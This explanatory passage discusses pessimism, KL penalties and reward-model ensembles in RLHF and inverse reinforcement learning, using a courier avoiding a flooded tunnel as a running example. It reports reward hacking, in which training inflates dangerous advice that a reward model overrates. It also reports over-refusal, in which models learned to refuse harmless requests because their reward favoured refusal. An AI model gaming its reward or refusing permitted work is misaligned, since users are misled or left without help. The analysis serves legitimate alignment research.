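The simplest response is to strengthen the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Raising its strength from 0.11 to 1 cuts the tunnel advice from 47% of answers to about 1 in 3,700. But if a dangerous answer that the reward model overrates and an excellent answer that deserves its score are equally rare and both score 1, the penalty holds them back equally. It also can't help if the starting model already recommends the tunnel too often.

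Pessimism is more selective because it lowers an option's estimated value more when there is less evidence about it. Suppose a familiar route has an estimated value of 5, give or take 0.2, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated value of 6, give or take 4. A pessimistic program compares the low ends of these ranges, 4.8 and 2, and takes the familiar route. Without this correction, a program that searches many unfamiliar routes tends to pick one whose value it has greatly overestimated. If 100 routes are all worth 5 and each estimate has a typical error of 2, the highest estimate will be about 10.

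Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turn this into an algorithm for rewards that are weighted sums of features. It finds all the weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well, and values each policy under the least favourable of them:

pessimistic value = estimated value − width of the confidence set × how poorly the data cover the policy's features

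In one constructed case with four actions, choosing by the best-fitting weights loses at least 0.1 on average, no matter how many comparisons the analyst collects. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. This guarantee requires the data to cover the features of the best policy, though not of every policy, so the pessimistic policy won't choose the best route if nobody has compared anything like it.

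Researchers disagree about whether the ordinary penalty already serves this purpose. Zhu and colleagues see it as a rough substitute for pessimism, whereas Song and colleagues suspect it is too weak. Greedy sampling supports Zhu's view when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, the factor of 22,000 makes Song's doubt more convincing.

Inverse reinforcement learning has its own version. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim and colleagues propose keeping only those reward functions under which every action that no demonstrator took is worse than the best alternative by at least a margin δ. They prove that any policy then falls short of the best one by at least:

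δ × share of time spent on unvisited actions − smallest permitted shortfall of any demonstrator

If the margin is 0.5, a policy spends 40% of its time on unvisited actions, and the best demonstrator may fall short by 0.1, then the policy falls short by at least 0.1. The analyst assumes the margin, and the demonstrations contain no evidence for its size.

The tunnel is a problem for all these methods because pessimism needs a lowest plausible value, which can't be inferred from the courier's refusals. If the tunnel could be worth −1,000,000, a pessimistic machine will accept almost any other loss to avoid even a tiny risk of it. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by assuming a maximum size for the weights, so for an option with no data, that assumption largely determines how pessimistic the algorithm is.

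Developers often estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and checking where they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the common ways of combining such an ensemble are special cases or approximations of one formula:

combined score = −β × log(average of exp(−score / β))

A large β gives nearly the plain average, and a small β gives nearly the lowest score. If three reward models score the tunnel advice at 1 and a fourth scores it at −9, a large β gives a score near −1.5 and a small β gives a score near −9.

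| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.5 |
| Average minus a deduction for disagreement, with β = 10 | −2.4 |
| Full formula, with β = 10 | −2.6 |
| Full formula, with β = 1 | −7.6 |
| Lowest score | −9 |

Ordinary answers score 0, so every rule here rejects the advice, although three of the four models would have recommended it on their own. But models trained on the same data can share a gap. If all four score the advice 1, every rule in the table does too.

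In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that too much caution early in training can backfire. They trained a model offline with three levels of caution, then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of damage rose from 31 to 43 to 146 as the initial caution increased. The evidence is weak because it comes from three settings and one arithmetic test. The gap between reward and true performance was also mostly negative, which by their own definition is the opposite of damage.

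Refusing to act has drawbacks when values are unknown, even though it can look like the safe choice. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests because their reward scheme favored refusal. When both roads are closed, a delivery robot that does not move has in effect selected the option of staying at home, which could be a serious mistake if the tunnel is dry.

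### What pessimism costs

Pessimism loses the most value when people avoid a situation for reasons unrelated to how good it is. For example, the courier avoids the tunnel because they don't know about the city's new pumps. The tunnel is now worth about 11 and the main road 10, so a machine that treats the tunnel as bad loses almost 1 every morning, or nearly 1,000 over 1,000 mornings.

Kim and colleagues test their main method in a simulated world that illustrates this, though they built it for another purpose. The world is a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that work as shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knows about only one portal and moves as if the others didn't exist. With five such demonstrators, 15 portals go unused. Requiring a margin on unvisited actions would make using those 15 look worse than walking, as if the demonstrators disliked them rather than didn't know about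 them.

The same happens when something is hard for people but easy for a machine. A courier with a bad knee never delivers to top-floor flats in buildings without lifts. A robot that climbs stairs well should take those deliveries, but if it treats every place the courier avoided as bad, it will leave the parcels in the lobby.

A pessimistic machine can also keep its mistaken beliefs because it avoids the options that would correct them, as in the hot stove effect. How cautious it is should therefore depend on why people stayed away. If they didn't know about an option or couldn't use it, a simple, low-risk test may be worthwhile, such as reading a water sensor or sending an empty van through on a dry day. When the reason is unknown and a mistake could kill someone, caution matters much more than the time lost.

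### Making a decision with a range of values

Suppose a self-driving delivery van, with the courier on board, finds a new route that is worth 3 more than the main road but has a small risk that floodwater sweeps the van into the tunnel. The courier's choices on flood days imply that the loss from that outcome would be between 1,000 and 2,000. The van should take the route if the probability of that outcome multiplied by the loss is less than 3.

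| Risk on each trip | Expected loss | Net gain from the new route | What the van should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | Take it |
| 0.002 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 | Ask |
| 0.004 | 4 to 8 | −5 to −1 | Stay on the main road |

For every loss in the range, any risk below 0.0015 is acceptable and any risk above 0.003 is unacceptable. The van needs more information about the courier's values only when the risk falls between those two thresholds.

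At a risk of 0.002, a van that assumes the worst case would refuse the new route, because it could be worse by 1. But refusing could also forgo a gain of 1, so the worst mistake is the same size either way. If every loss between 1,000 and 2,000 is equally likely, learning the true loss is worth 0.25 per trip on average. This hardly justifies interrupting the courier for a single delivery, but over 1,000 deliveries it is worth 250. The van should therefore ask once and remember the answer, using the main road until the courier replies.

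A useful question would be whether the courier would accept a 2-in-1,000 risk of being swept into the flooded tunnel in return for a gain of 3. A yes implies that the courier values the loss from being swept in at less than 1,500, and a no implies more than that. People tend to overstate what they would give up, so a no is weak evidence when the stated loss is only slightly above 1,500. If the courier states a loss of 1,600, dividing by the median exaggeration of 1.35 gives about 1,200, which is below 1,500, so the van should take the route after all.

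From only the 1,000 mornings without a tunnel trip, the van couldn't decide what to do even in the first row of the table. Those mornings imply that the tunnel is worth at least 5.7 less than the main road, but not how much less. At a risk of 0.001, the expected loss could be 0.006 or 6,000. The minimum of 5.7 would settle the decision only if the risk were above 53%, in which case the van should refuse.

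The range also depends on whether anyone is in the van. Part of the courier's loss is probably the fear of drowning, which doesn't apply to an empty vehicle. If only the van and the parcels are at stake, the expected loss is 580, so even a risk of 0.002 adds only about 1.2 per trip and the new route is worth taking.

A 0.001 risk of disaster on each trip becomes a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 trips. The courier's price for the small risk may not hold for the larger one, so the van's operator should ask the courier about the total risk before adopting the route permanently.

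### What developers should disclose

Developers should publish more than a reward model's test accuracy, which leaves out most of what users need to know. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluating the final system with new human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and checks of whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The human judgements should cover the trained system's answers, which may differ greatly from those in the dataset. For each important type of answer, developers should also report how much training increased its frequency and whether a person, an AI system or only the reward model judged the new examples.

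Users also need to know where the value of any situation people avoid came from and what the machine will do if that value is uncertain. An entry for the flooded tunnel might read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direct evidence | No trips in 1,000 mornings |
| Reason for the absence | The courier knows the tunnel, could use it and prefers not to |
| Indirect evidence | Choices between the main road, the bridge and the side road on flood days |
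| Estimated loss | 1,000 to 2,000 for being swept into the flooded tunnel with the courier on board |
| Main assumptions | The courier believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 and chooses the best option; floods don't otherwise change how good the roads are |
| Effect of a wrong assumption | If the courier believes the risk is 1 in 100, the loss is 100 to 200 |
| Values still unknown | A dry trip through the tunnel; how the courier ranks the outcomes inside it |
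| Action on a route that gains 3 | Take it below a risk of 0.0015, refuse above 0.003, ask in between |
| When to review the entry | After new flood defences, a change of vehicle or a different courier |
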